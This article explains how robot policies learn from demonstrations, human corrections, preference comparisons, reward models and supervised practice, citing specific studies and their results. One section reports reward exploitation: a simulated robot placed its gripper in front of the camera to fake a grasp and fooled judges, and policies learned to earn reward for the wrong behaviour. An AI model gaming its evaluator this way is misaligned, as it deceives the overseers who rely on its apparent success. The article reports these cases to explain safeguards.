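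Suppose a robot picks up a towel 95% of the time, flattens it 75% of the time and folds it 35% of the time. Picking up then gets 13% of the corrections, flattening 28% and folding 59%. The minimum of 5% helps prevent the policy from forgetting steps it already does well.

### When copying alone may be enough

Some theorists doubt that long tasks are as hard for behavioural cloning as T²ε suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses policies trained with the same logarithmic error used to train language models, and assumes that one of the policies the training can produce matches the expert exactly. If the total reward also has a fixed range, such as 1 for a folded towel and 0 otherwise, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. One reason is that longer demonstrations contain more examples. Without further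 assumptions about the policies, interactive methods such as DAgger can't improve on this in the worst case.

Robots often don't meet these conditions. If an operator reacts to something outside the robot's camera view, as in the Maniformer team's test with the hidden block, no policy that relies on the camera can match the operator exactly. Robot actions are also usually continuous quantities, such as joint angles. A policy can match a person's choice of word exactly, but its joint angles will almost always be slightly off.

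*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how much these small differences can matter. Even when the expert moves smoothly and predictably, in a system where disturbances die out quickly, a smooth, predictable policy that learns only from the expert's data can make errors during a task that are exponentially larger than its errors on that data. The policy has learned what to do on the expert's path but not how to react beside it, so its reactions may push it further away. If each step increased a deviation by 5%, for example, one millimetre would become 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

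Their result allows exceptions. Policies that choose partly at random or plan several actions at once may avoid the problem, and experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this is partly why many robot policies predict chunks of actions. Hugging Face's 83-second fold takes about 2,500 commands, but a policy that plans one second at a time makes only 83 decisions. Each decision is harder to get right, though, because it covers a whole second.

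The problem may also disappear if the expert's data covers enough surrounding situations. People can provide some of this coverage without watching the policy run. Ai, Luey and colleagues mention DART, a method in which software disturbs the robot during a demonstration so that the recording shows how the person recovers. Operators can also stage failures on purpose, but Hu and colleagues warn that these may not resemble the mistakes a trained policy makes. Corrections avoid that risk because they respond to failures the policy itself produces.

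### What corrections cost

Someone has to watch the robot constantly, and the wait for each correction grows as the policy improves. If a robot fails once in 100 folds and each fold takes 83 seconds, the person watches for about 2.3 hours per failure. At one failure in 1,000 folds, that rises to about 23 hours. Ai, Luey and colleagues measured how long operators spent controlling the robot but not how long they spent watching it, so the 72% reduction overstates how much human time the later rounds saved.

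Software can reduce the work people do by detecting likely failures and alerting a person to help. *Easy-IIL* (2026) lets a second robot-control method, which needs only one or a few demonstrations, provide most of the corrections. The paper reports similar performance with 9 to 10 times less human work. This approach only works for tasks that the second method can already do.

People may also take over too late. Gao and colleagues point out that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Late corrections can also teach bad habits, because the recording starts with a recovery. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that showed the policy's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds, so they could intervene before an error. Policies trained on these early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary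 recovery movements as policies trained on ordinary corrections.

Yet earlier takeovers didn't make the policies much more successful. After behavioural cloning on five corrected episodes per task, policies averaged 37% success across four tasks with ordinary corrections and 40% with early ones. A mixture of both reached 52%. Each task had only 25 trials, so some of that difference may be chance, but it fits Hu and colleagues' finding that robots benefit from seeing recoveries. A policy apparently needs some examples of recovery, but too many can make it back away when nothing is wrong.

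Correctors can also be inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people act partly from memory, so they may respond differently to the same situation. Someone who has just failed to grasp a towel from the left may try from the right, but a policy that receives only the current image has no record of the failed attempt. People also differ in when they intervene. When three operators taught a robot to hang mugs in a study by Ai, Luey and colleagues, two each controlled it for about 16% of the first round and the third for 35%.

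Some errors come from the controls. According to *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), virtual-reality controllers tire operators and make it hard to judge position in tasks that require millimetre accuracy.

Human corrections are also harder to record for robot hands with many joints. If the robot's fingers are closed around a pen and the operator takes over with open fingers, the robot's hand suddenly opens. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* that the start of a recorded correction may show the operator matching the robot's hand position instead of correcting the failure. Their system returns the robot to a moment before the failure, shows the operator both hand positions and gradually transfers control over two seconds.

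### Corrections are also demonstrations

Most of these policies learn from corrections by copying them, as with Hugging Face's takeovers, so a team that switches to corrections is still teaching by demonstration. Hu and colleagues kept the same training objective, and Xu and colleagues mixed corrected episodes with ordinary demonstrations in equal numbers.

When a person takes over from a robot, they show what to do and also imply that the policy's own action was unsuitable. Behavioural cloning can use only the demonstration, so researchers usually discard the policy's actions. Keeping them can hurt performance. When Ai, Luey and colleagues trained on everything in the corrected episodes, including the robot's own movements, the policy still reached 88% on the fridge task but only 11% on the strawberries.

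Jiang and colleagues found a way to use the rejected actions. While the person steered, their software recorded what the policy would have done from the same position. They then trained the policy to prefer the person's movement to its own. With the same early corrections, this method averaged 54% success, compared with 40% for cloning. But when they used it on the mixture of early and ordinary corrections that had worked best for cloning, success fell to 12%.

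## Human judgements as a training signal

A person needs skill with a robot's controls to correct it, but not to choose the better of two attempts. Training then has to turn many such choices into a policy.

### From choices to a reward

Preference learning repeats five steps:

1. The policy attempts the task several times while software records it.
2. A person watches two of the recordings, A and B, and picks the better one.
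3. Software stores the choice along with both recordings.
4. Training adjusts a reward model so that its scores agree with the choices made so far.
5. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to earn higher scores, and the cycle starts again with the new policy.

The person never gives a score, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R(A) is the total score for trajectory A, then

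P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose the reward model scores a neat fold 3 and a crooked fold 1. The formula predicts that a person will choose the neat fold with probability 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7) = 0.88. The probability would be 0.5 if the scores were equal and 0.98 if the neat fold scored 4 points higher.

The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice, as it is for a language model predicting the next token. If the person picks the neat fold, the error is 0.13. If they pick the crooked one, it is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores closer together.

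Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 103 and 101 also give 0.88, so comparisons alone can rank attempts but can't show whether any of them is good enough. If the robot drops the towel every time, one of the drops will still score highest.

### How much one choice tells the robot

A choice between two attempts has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate reward functions, and one matches what the person wants. The best possible question rules out half of the remaining candidates, whichever answer the person gives. Nine such questions leave about two candidates, so finding the right one takes at least ten.

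A realistic reward might combine ten features, such as speed and neatness. If each feature can have any of 100 weights, there are 10²⁰ possible rewards, and finding the right one would take at least 67 questions with two possible answers each.

Demonstrations contain much more data. One minute on a robot with 14 joints and 50 commands a second contains

60 × 50 × 14 = 42,000 numbers.

Most of the 42,000 numbers in a one-minute demonstration are redundant. Suppose one in 1,000 is new, and each new number has one of 256 possible values, which takes 8 bits to record. The demonstration then holds 42 × 8 = 336 bits. A judge who needs four seconds per comparison provides at most 15 bits in the same minute. One in 1,000 is a guess, but the share of new numbers would have to be about one in 22,000 for the demonstration to provide as few bits as the judge.

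Demonstrations and comparisons also provide different kinds of information. A demonstration shows one acceptable way to fold a towel, while a comparison can cover results that no demonstrator would produce. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) describe comparisons as much easier for people than demonstrations but far less informative, so they also ask people about features of the robot's behaviour. If someone says they chose a fold because its corners line up, the robot learns more than it would from the choice alone.

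Another approach is to use demonstrations to narrow the search before asking for preferences, as Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) do in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They consider preferences alone very inefficient, because the robot has to learn a complicated function from yes-or-no answers. If a demonstration reduced the 1,000 candidates to 30, five good questions could identify the right one instead of ten.

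### Choosing better questions

Asking a person to compare two randomly chosen attempts often provides little information. If 990 of the 1,000 candidates rank the same fold higher, the person will probably prefer it too, and the answer will rule out only ten candidates. Such a question provides about 0.08 bits on average, so it takes about 12 of them to provide as much information as one that splits the candidates evenly.

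In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had software design the questions. The software tracks how plausible each candidate reward is, then generates two trajectories for a person to compare, chosen so that the answer should rule out as many candidates as possible. The trajectories must obey the physics of the car or robot, so the person compares movements that it could really make. In a driving simulation, this method found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or couldn't generate new trajectories.

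The question that best splits the candidates may be too hard for a person to answer. A question comparing two folds whose edges differ by two millimetres might split the candidates evenly, but most people would have to guess. Later methods therefore also consider how confidently a person can answer.

Choosing each question separately also takes computing time, and each question has to wait for the previous answer, so several people can't judge at once. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik and Sadigh (2024) choose questions in batches instead. A batch should contain varied questions, since ten that all test neatness would mostly repeat each other.

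### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that preference learning could train neural networks on fairly complex tasks. They used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The training software learned the goal from people, mostly contractors, who compared clips lasting one or two seconds. It had no access to the true reward or the game score.

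The judges took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The games took 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results. Human feedback beat the true reward in a racing game, because judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the policy never got past the first level.

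The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers needed two hours to write a reward for a backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

But the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time during that hour of judging. The Atari policies ran for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 of those steps, about 0.6%, and the reward model scored the rest.

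Preferences therefore reduced the amount of human labelling but not the number of trials. This is a good tradeoff in simulation, where trials are cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labels. On a physical robot, the trials would account for most of the cost. If a robot practised folding towels for 70 hours at 50 seconds per attempt, someone would have to reset the table about 5,000 times. At the American wage of $40 an hour used earlier, supervising those 70 hours would cost $2,800, compared with $40 for an hour of judging.

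A judge can make more comparisons from the same attempts by pairing them in different ways. Fifty attempts make 1,225 pairs, but if the judge is consistent, the answers amount to one ranking of the 50 attempts, which holds at most 214 bits of information. Training still requires new attempts to test whether a different movement would work better.

The simulated backflipper started from random movements. A robot that has already learned most of the task by copying can manage with fewer trials.

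### Reward models for many tasks

The reward model for backflips was useless for other tasks. Researchers have since built general reward models, which take a video and a written instruction and estimate how well the robot carried it out. If such a model works on new tasks, nobody has to collect hundreds of comparisons for each one.

These models also need a lot of data. VLAC (2025) learned from 300,000 recordings of people and robots, and Robo-Dopamine (2025) learned from 100,000. The models also need examples of failure, which most robot datasets lack.

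In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made artificial failures from successful recordings. If a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, their software can pair it with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove", so that the video deserves the lowest score. The software also cut videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway through. Combining these with real evaluations of robot policies that people had scored produced 45,072 training examples, each with a score from 1 to 5.

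The RoboReward team tested 22 models on 2,831 examples whose scores a person had checked. The written tasks were different from those used in training. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average. The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. Newer models may do better. Without the artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

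The averages hide large differences between datasets. The best model overall was off by 1.39 points on recordings from one two-armed robot. This makes it risky to trust a reward model on an unfamiliar robot without checking some of its scores.

Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm by reinforcement learning on two tasks that were new to the reward models. They compared the results with training on a person's judgements of success or failure, using 20 trials for each figure:

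| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A reward model with an average error of 0.91 points was almost useless for the monkey task, while one with an error of 0.67 recovered much of the benefit of a human judge. More accurate reward models generally produced better policies in simulation too.

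RoboReward learns from scores, whereas *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines scores with comparisons. Successful demonstrations are easy to score by how far into the recording each frame comes, as in Hugging Face's project. Failures are harder to score because the robot may pick up a towel, drop it and pick it up again, so a later frame may not show more progress. Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one only requires knowing that the successful one was better.

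Software made the comparisons in *Robometer* without new human judgements. It paired successes with failures, and videos of the right task with videos of the wrong one. It also reversed parts of successful videos, so that the robot seemed to undo its work, and marked these as worse. The training data included more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions. The recordings showed six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six were missing from the training data. The test measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, and the better of the two RoboReward models scored 0.50. If there were no ties, these scores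 would mean that the models put 82% and 75% of pairs in the right order.

The comparisons accounted for much of the improvement. A version trained only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54 without recordings of failures, and adding those recordings raised it to 0.64. Failed attempts can therefore be useful for training a judge, even though they would be harmful to copy.

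Reinforcement learning with rewards from Robometer raised a π0 policy's success rate on one real task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, and a person only had to reset the scene. With rewards from RoboReward, the policy reached 55%. Forty-five minutes is far less than 70 hours, but π0 had already been trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data.

When the researchers used Robometer to detect failures in seven tasks, it did worst on folding a towel. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.58 for the towel and 0.81 on average. The test had only 100 recordings, so the score for a single task is rough. Still, a reward model for laundry has to distinguish badly folded towels from well-folded ones, and the two can look much alike.

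Robometer also can't detect force or a weak grip until something visible happens. Liang and colleagues warn that it may miss rare failures and forget important events in long tasks. Among other remedies, they suggest larger and more carefully chosen collections of failures, which someone would have to record on robots.

### When judges disagree

People make mistakes and sometimes disagree. In the Atari experiments, training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer comparisons from a program that knew the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that errors, differences between contractors and uneven working hours may explain the gap.

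*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* allowed for errors by assuming that 10% of answers were random, so about 5% were wrong, since a random choice between two options is right half the time. This prevents one careless answer from changing the reward model too much, but it doesn't recover the lost information. If 5% of answers are wrong, each is worth at most about 0.71 bits, and identifying one reward function among 1,000 candidates takes about 14 questions instead of ten.

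Clear instructions also help. Judges comparing clips of a four-legged robot had to prefer the one in which it was standing upright, and to consider speed only if the clips were equal in that respect. With these instructions, human feedback worked better than the program's. Judges could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell. The researchers used comparisons mainly because judges found it easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

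These methods work less well when people want different things. If half the judges prefer a fast fold and half prefer a neat one, a single reward model trained on all their judgements will give the two folds about the same score. Asking more people won't change that, because the disagreement is a real difference in preference, not error. The robot needs to know which fold the towel's owner prefers, which could mean a separate reward for each household or a setting for speed and neatness.

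### When policies exploit the reward

Reinforcement learning encourages any behavior the reward model scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake. In one experiment that OpenAI describes, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human judges were fooled too, so more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

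A reward model can also fail because its comparisons are out of date. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some policies for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies repeated endlessly. The early comparisons gave the reward model too little information about situations that only later policies reached. Collecting new comparisons throughout training reduced this problem.

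Liang and colleagues found a similar fault when they tested RoboReward on a real robot. RoboReward often gave the highest reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) emphasises precision, the share of attempts marked as successful that actually succeeded. Precision can be low even when the reward model is usually right. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the reward model judges 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly. It rewards 45 successes and 95 failures, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to failures.

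If those errors are random, the robot can still learn, because a success earns a reward nine times as often as a failure. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the robot can earn full reward without ever doing the task. This happens, for example, if the model always rewards picking up the red cup when the task is to pick up the blue one.

The best safeguard is to have people regularly check high-scoring attempts, since training will reinforce those. Extra cameras or force sensors can also reveal failures that a single camera view misses. These checks take more human time or equipment, so counting only the comparisons overstates the saving in labels.

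### Why judgements matter when data is plentiful

People don't always want a robot to do a task the way they do it themselves. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 people drove in a simulator and, in a later session, rode as passengers in simulated self-driving cars. One car copied their own driving without their knowledge, and others drove more aggressively, more defensively or like another participant.

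Most participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. They also tended to think the style they preferred was theirs, when it usually wasn't. The participants were all students and the cars weren't real, so the size of the difference may not apply to other drivers. But the study shows why more recordings of someone's driving may not reveal how they want to be driven, since a car that copied them perfectly could still be too aggressive for them.

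Demonstrations of household work can also differ from what the robot's buyer wants. An operator paid by the episode may fold laundry quickly, while the buyer would happily wait another minute for straight edges. Even a million of the operator's folds wouldn't show that preference.

Generalist raises this issue in its announcement of GEN-1, despite having over half a million hours of data. GEN-1 sometimes improvises, for example by shaking a bag to settle an object inside or reaching for a falling object. Improvising can rescue a task, but shaking a bag could also break what's in it. Generalist describes success as "task-specific, workflow-specific, and ultimately user-defined", and adds that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. The company wants better ways to steer its models towards what users want.

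Instead of making comparisons, a user can ask the robot to be gentle, or can record a few demonstrations in the style they want. People can also rate existing recordings, as Physical Intelligence did for π0.7, and the policy can learn from the ratings without a reward model. Comparisons are most useful when people can recognise what they want but can't easily describe or demonstrate it.

Language models have the same problem despite their huge supply of text. The web contains good and bad summaries, and predicting the next token doesn't show a model which kind a reader wants. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how OpenAI used preferences to train a model to summarise text. People compared two summaries, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices, then used it to help improve the summaries. To get more reliable judgements, OpenAI hired a few contractors instead of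 a large crowd of online workers.

Developers train language models on human preferences for reasons other than a shortage of text. These preferences are also much easier to collect for language models than for robots, because a language model can write two summaries in seconds for a person to compare.

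## Robot practice under human supervision

Attempts on a physical robot are slow, so current systems try to learn as much as possible from each one. They start with a policy trained to copy demonstrations and let it practise. People correct it where it fails and judge how each attempt turned out, which lets the policy learn from what the robot did without help.

### One cycle of practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a cycle of this kind called RECAP, which they developed at Physical Intelligence. For folding a towel, it would work like this:

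1. Behavioural cloning on demonstrations produces a first policy.
2. The robot attempts the fold many times. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when the robot gets into trouble.
3. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Software estimates how much better or worse each action made the outcome.
5. Researchers retrain the policy with these estimates, and the robot practises again.

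Step 4 relies on a value function, a learned function that predicts from the current camera images how an attempt will turn out. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every time step it uses and a large extra penalty if it fails. In an attempt that is going to succeed, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. Write V(oₜ) for the value at time t. The advantage of an action is

(rewards over the next N steps) + V(oₜ₊N) − V(oₜ),

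which measures whether things went better or worse than expected. Amin and colleagues used 50 steps, or one second.

Suppose the value is −1,000, meaning the fold should take another 20 seconds. If the value one second later is −950, the advantage is −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0, because the robot made the expected progress. If the robot picks up both corners neatly and the value rises to −900, the advantage is +50, a saving of one second. If it drops the towel and the value falls to −1,300, the advantage is −350, a loss of seven seconds. One judgement at the end of an attempt can therefore help score every moment in it, provided the value function has been trained on enough similar attempts to predict well.

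### How RECAP uses the estimates

RECAP adds a short text to the policy's input during training. The text is "Advantage: positive" if an action's advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to predict the recorded action in both cases, so it can learn from clumsy attempts without treating them as good examples. When the robot is running, the software always supplies the positive text.

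Suppose that in one situation the robot reached for the towel's left corner in 80 of 100 recorded attempts and for the right corner in 20. The advantage was positive for a quarter of the left reaches (20) and three-quarters of the right reaches (15). A policy that copied every attempt would reach right 20% of the time. A policy given the positive text would reach right 15 / 35 = 43% of the time. The next round of practice would include more reaches to the right, so the policy could keep shifting in that direction.

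Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's practice counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to 10%. They marked every human correction as positive, which assumes that people always correct the robot well.

The experiments measured throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, which rises with both speed and reliability. The gains below are relative to the same model after training on demonstrations of the task.

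| Task | Practice data | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 attempts without corrections | throughput up about 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 attempts, 287 more with corrections | throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 414 attempts, 429 more with corrections | throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling boxes | 1,200 attempts, 720 more with corrections | throughput doubled |

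After practice, success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Practice halved the espresso failures to below 10%, so the failure rate beforehand was up to about 20%. The box policy's throughput fell after the first round of practice and improved only after the second. The team ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight.

This practice took a lot of robot time. Each espresso attempt had a limit of 200 seconds, so 843 attempts of that length would take 47 hours. The 1,920 box attempts, at 600 seconds each, would take 320 hours.

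The team tested whether practice could stop the robot from making one mistake, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected episodes for the same experiment, so it's unclear how much people helped.

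### HIL-SERL

An earlier system, HIL-SERL, learned narrower skills much faster. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues used it for tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt over two pulleys. The policy's only pretrained component was a small image network, trained on ImageNet rather than robot data.

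For each task, an operator spent about five minutes recording examples of success and failure to train a classifier that gave the reward. The operator then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practised, and the operator took over with a 3D mouse when it got stuck or was about to do something it couldn't undo.

A second network, the critic, learned to predict the future reward for each possible action, and training moved the policy towards actions that the critic scored highly. Each update took half its examples from human data and half from practice. The corrections went into both halves, so the policy learned from them more often than from its own movements.

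Luo and colleagues also found that the policy improved faster when the operator made a specific correction and then let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success early in training, because the robot may then earn rewards in situations it can't yet handle alone, which makes the critic too optimistic. As the policies improved, the operators needed to intervene less, and eventually not at all.

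For most tasks, Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which copies human corrections, giving both methods the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of every task below.

| Task | Robot training time | HG-DAgger success | HG-DAgger time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
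| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

Luo and colleagues report an average of 49.7% for imitation. This includes two tasks, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip and flipping an object in a pan, where corrections were impractical and the policy copied demonstrations instead. HG-DAgger averaged 54% on the other tasks.

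The extra speed comes partly from the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards worth less. If γ is 0.99, success after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and success after 50 is worth 0.61, so training favors faster policies. A policy trained to copy people isn't rewarded for speed, and it copies their hesitations too.

A robot with a 3% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row, so a perfect score in 100 trials doesn't mean that the robot never fails. The tasks were also narrow. Each policy learned one skill, and for several tasks the robot started with the part already in its gripper.

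### Practice in fleets

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to many robots at once in *Learning while Deploying*. They trained one policy on 16 two-armed AgiBot robots that restocked shelves, packed shoes and made tea, juice and cocktails. The robots sent data from their attempts to a central computer, which sent back an updated policy every 50 training steps. People intervened when necessary.

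Four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours in total, brought the average score across eight tasks to 0.95. On the four long tasks, each lasting three to five minutes, the average was 0.91. This score includes half credit for steps the robot completed imperfectly or on a second try, so it isn't quite a success rate. On the same four tasks, copying demonstrations scored 0.68, HG-DAgger scored 0.73, and a version of RECAP that Wang and colleagues built themselves scored 0.77.

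The strongest later result comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which used up to 96 AgiBot robots. The policies first learned from demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only reset the scenes and marked each attempt as a success or failure. Of these attempts, the policies copied only the successful ones.

The researchers used the failures to choose what to practise. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of video and joint readings from just before the end of the attempt, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and used those moments more often in training. If one robot failed while lining up a plug, the policy would train on more examples of other robots lining one up correctly. This method needs no value function, and it's closer to selective imitation than to the reinforcement learning in HIL-SERL.

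Average success over five tasks, including folding clothes and packing a phone into its box, rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not been used to collect data. Six human operators steering the robots through the same tasks averaged about 81%.

The researchers also ran their own version of RECAP, which averaged about 86% success. It reduced failures by a quarter relative to the starting policies, less than the halving that Amin and colleagues reported on their hardest tasks. On packing phones it scored 75%, slightly below the starting policy's 79%. This isn't a fair test of the original RECAP, because the researchers used an older model, π0, and only one round of practice, but it suggests that RECAP's gains depend on the details of the setup.

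More robots generally led to better policies. The success rate for packing phones was 87% after practice with 16 robots and 98% with 96. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleet collected six times as much data, and more varied data. With only eight robots, practice made the policy worse on two tasks, perhaps because the successful attempts didn't cover enough of the policy's failures.

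### What pretraining and practice each contribute

The fleet experiments show roughly how much each kind of training contributed. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the pretrained π0 model had an average success rate of 36.3% after training on demonstrations of each task. Corrections raised this to 81.0%, and the robots' own practice raised it to 97.3%. Practice added the fewest percentage points but removed 86% of the remaining failures, which matters more to someone who wants to leave a robot unattended.

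Wang and colleagues tested an intermediate stage in which they applied reinforcement learning to existing recordings, including earlier policies' failures, before any live practice. This raised the score on long tasks from 0.68 to 0.79, and live practice then raised it to 0.91. About half of the improvement therefore came from making better use of old data.

Amin and colleagues also found that each stage of training helped. They pretrained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, trained it on demonstrations of the task, and then let it practise. When they tried two other reinforcement learning methods on the same practice data, neither improved much on the policy from before practice, so the gains depended on the training method as well as the data.

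These comparisons don't show what the same practice would achieve without pretraining. HIL-SERL shows that broad robot pretraining isn't necessary for skills that take a few seconds in a fixed setting.

Practice may also improve a robot's performance on tasks it hasn't practised. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained policies on different numbers of tasks in MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark. Practising a greater variety of tasks led to greater improvement on unseen ones. Methods with a critic improved performance on unseen tasks much more than copying successful attempts did. The 96-robot study tested policies on the tasks they had practised, so its result doesn't contradict this one.

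It isn't possible to divide the credit in this way for GEN-1. Generalist lists "learning from experience (RL)" and "multimodal human guidance" among the techniques behind it, but the company's announcement doesn't include:

- the reinforcement learning algorithm, or where the rewards come from;
- how many attempts the robots made, and whether they count towards the hour of robot data per task;
- what the human guidance consists of and how much of it people gave;
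- a test of GEN-1 without either technique.

Generalist credits part of GEN-1's speed to learning from experience. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0, and can work faster than its demonstrations. Practice is a plausible reason, since robots trained with HIL-SERL also became faster than those trained by imitation. But Generalist also credits a new way of running the model and pretraining on recordings of people working at full speed, so it is unclear how much practice contributed.

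### Why practice needs a competent policy

Korniak and colleagues assume that the starting policy sometimes succeeds. How often it succeeds affects how long the robot takes to collect successful attempts. Suppose a task has six steps, and an attempt and reset together take 170 seconds. If the robot completes each step half the time, it finishes the whole task in 0.5⁶ = 1.6% of attempts, or about once every three hours. If it completes each step 90% of the time, it finishes 53% of attempts and succeeds about every five minutes. Collecting 100 successes would take about 300 hours in the first case and 9 in the second.

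If every attempt fails, the value function can't learn which situations lead to success, and there are no successful attempts to copy.

Methods such as RECAP also depend on actions that a robot or person has already tried. In the towel example, the policy could shift towards the right corner because the robot had reached for it 20 times. If it had never done so, the positive text would have had no reaches towards that corner to select. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore little and rely on randomness in the policy and human corrections to find new solutions.

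Luo and colleagues tested how much human help mattered on three tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and flipped the object in all of them, but it never fitted the dashboard panel. With corrections and far fewer demonstrations, it fitted the panel every time. Corrections can therefore make up for a weak starting policy, because they take the robot to situations it wouldn't reach alone.

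### Resetting, judging and watching

In some HIL-SERL tasks, a programmed movement returned the robot to its starting position after each attempt. That is enough to reset the task when a memory card stays in the gripper, but it wouldn't unfold a shirt or empty a cup of espresso. The 96-robot project used no corrections after the initial training, but people still reset every scene.

Judging success can also be difficult. The HIL-SERL classifier was more than 95% accurate, but that can be too low if software checks for success throughout an attempt. A classifier that checked 50 times, with an independent 1% chance each time of mistaking failure for success, would wrongly reward 39% of failed attempts. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, the operators had to record extra examples to fix such mistakes. Amin and colleagues had people judge several aspects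 of each attempt, then used software to combine the answers into one label.

Exploration can damage equipment as well. In HIL-SERL, the robot's early movements were partly random, so a separate controller limited how hard it could push against things. The motherboard used in training still worked afterward. A pretrained policy usually moves more sensibly from the start, which reduces the risk but also makes the policy less likely to discover a better method.

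The number of robots that one person can supervise depends on what the person has to do. Suppose resetting the scene and marking the result takes r seconds, and the robot then works alone for T seconds. One person can keep at most

(T + r) / r

robots busy. Packing a phone takes about 150 seconds. If r is 20, one person could look after eight robots, and a fleet of 96 would need 12 people. Folding a shirt takes about 40 seconds, so one person could manage only three.

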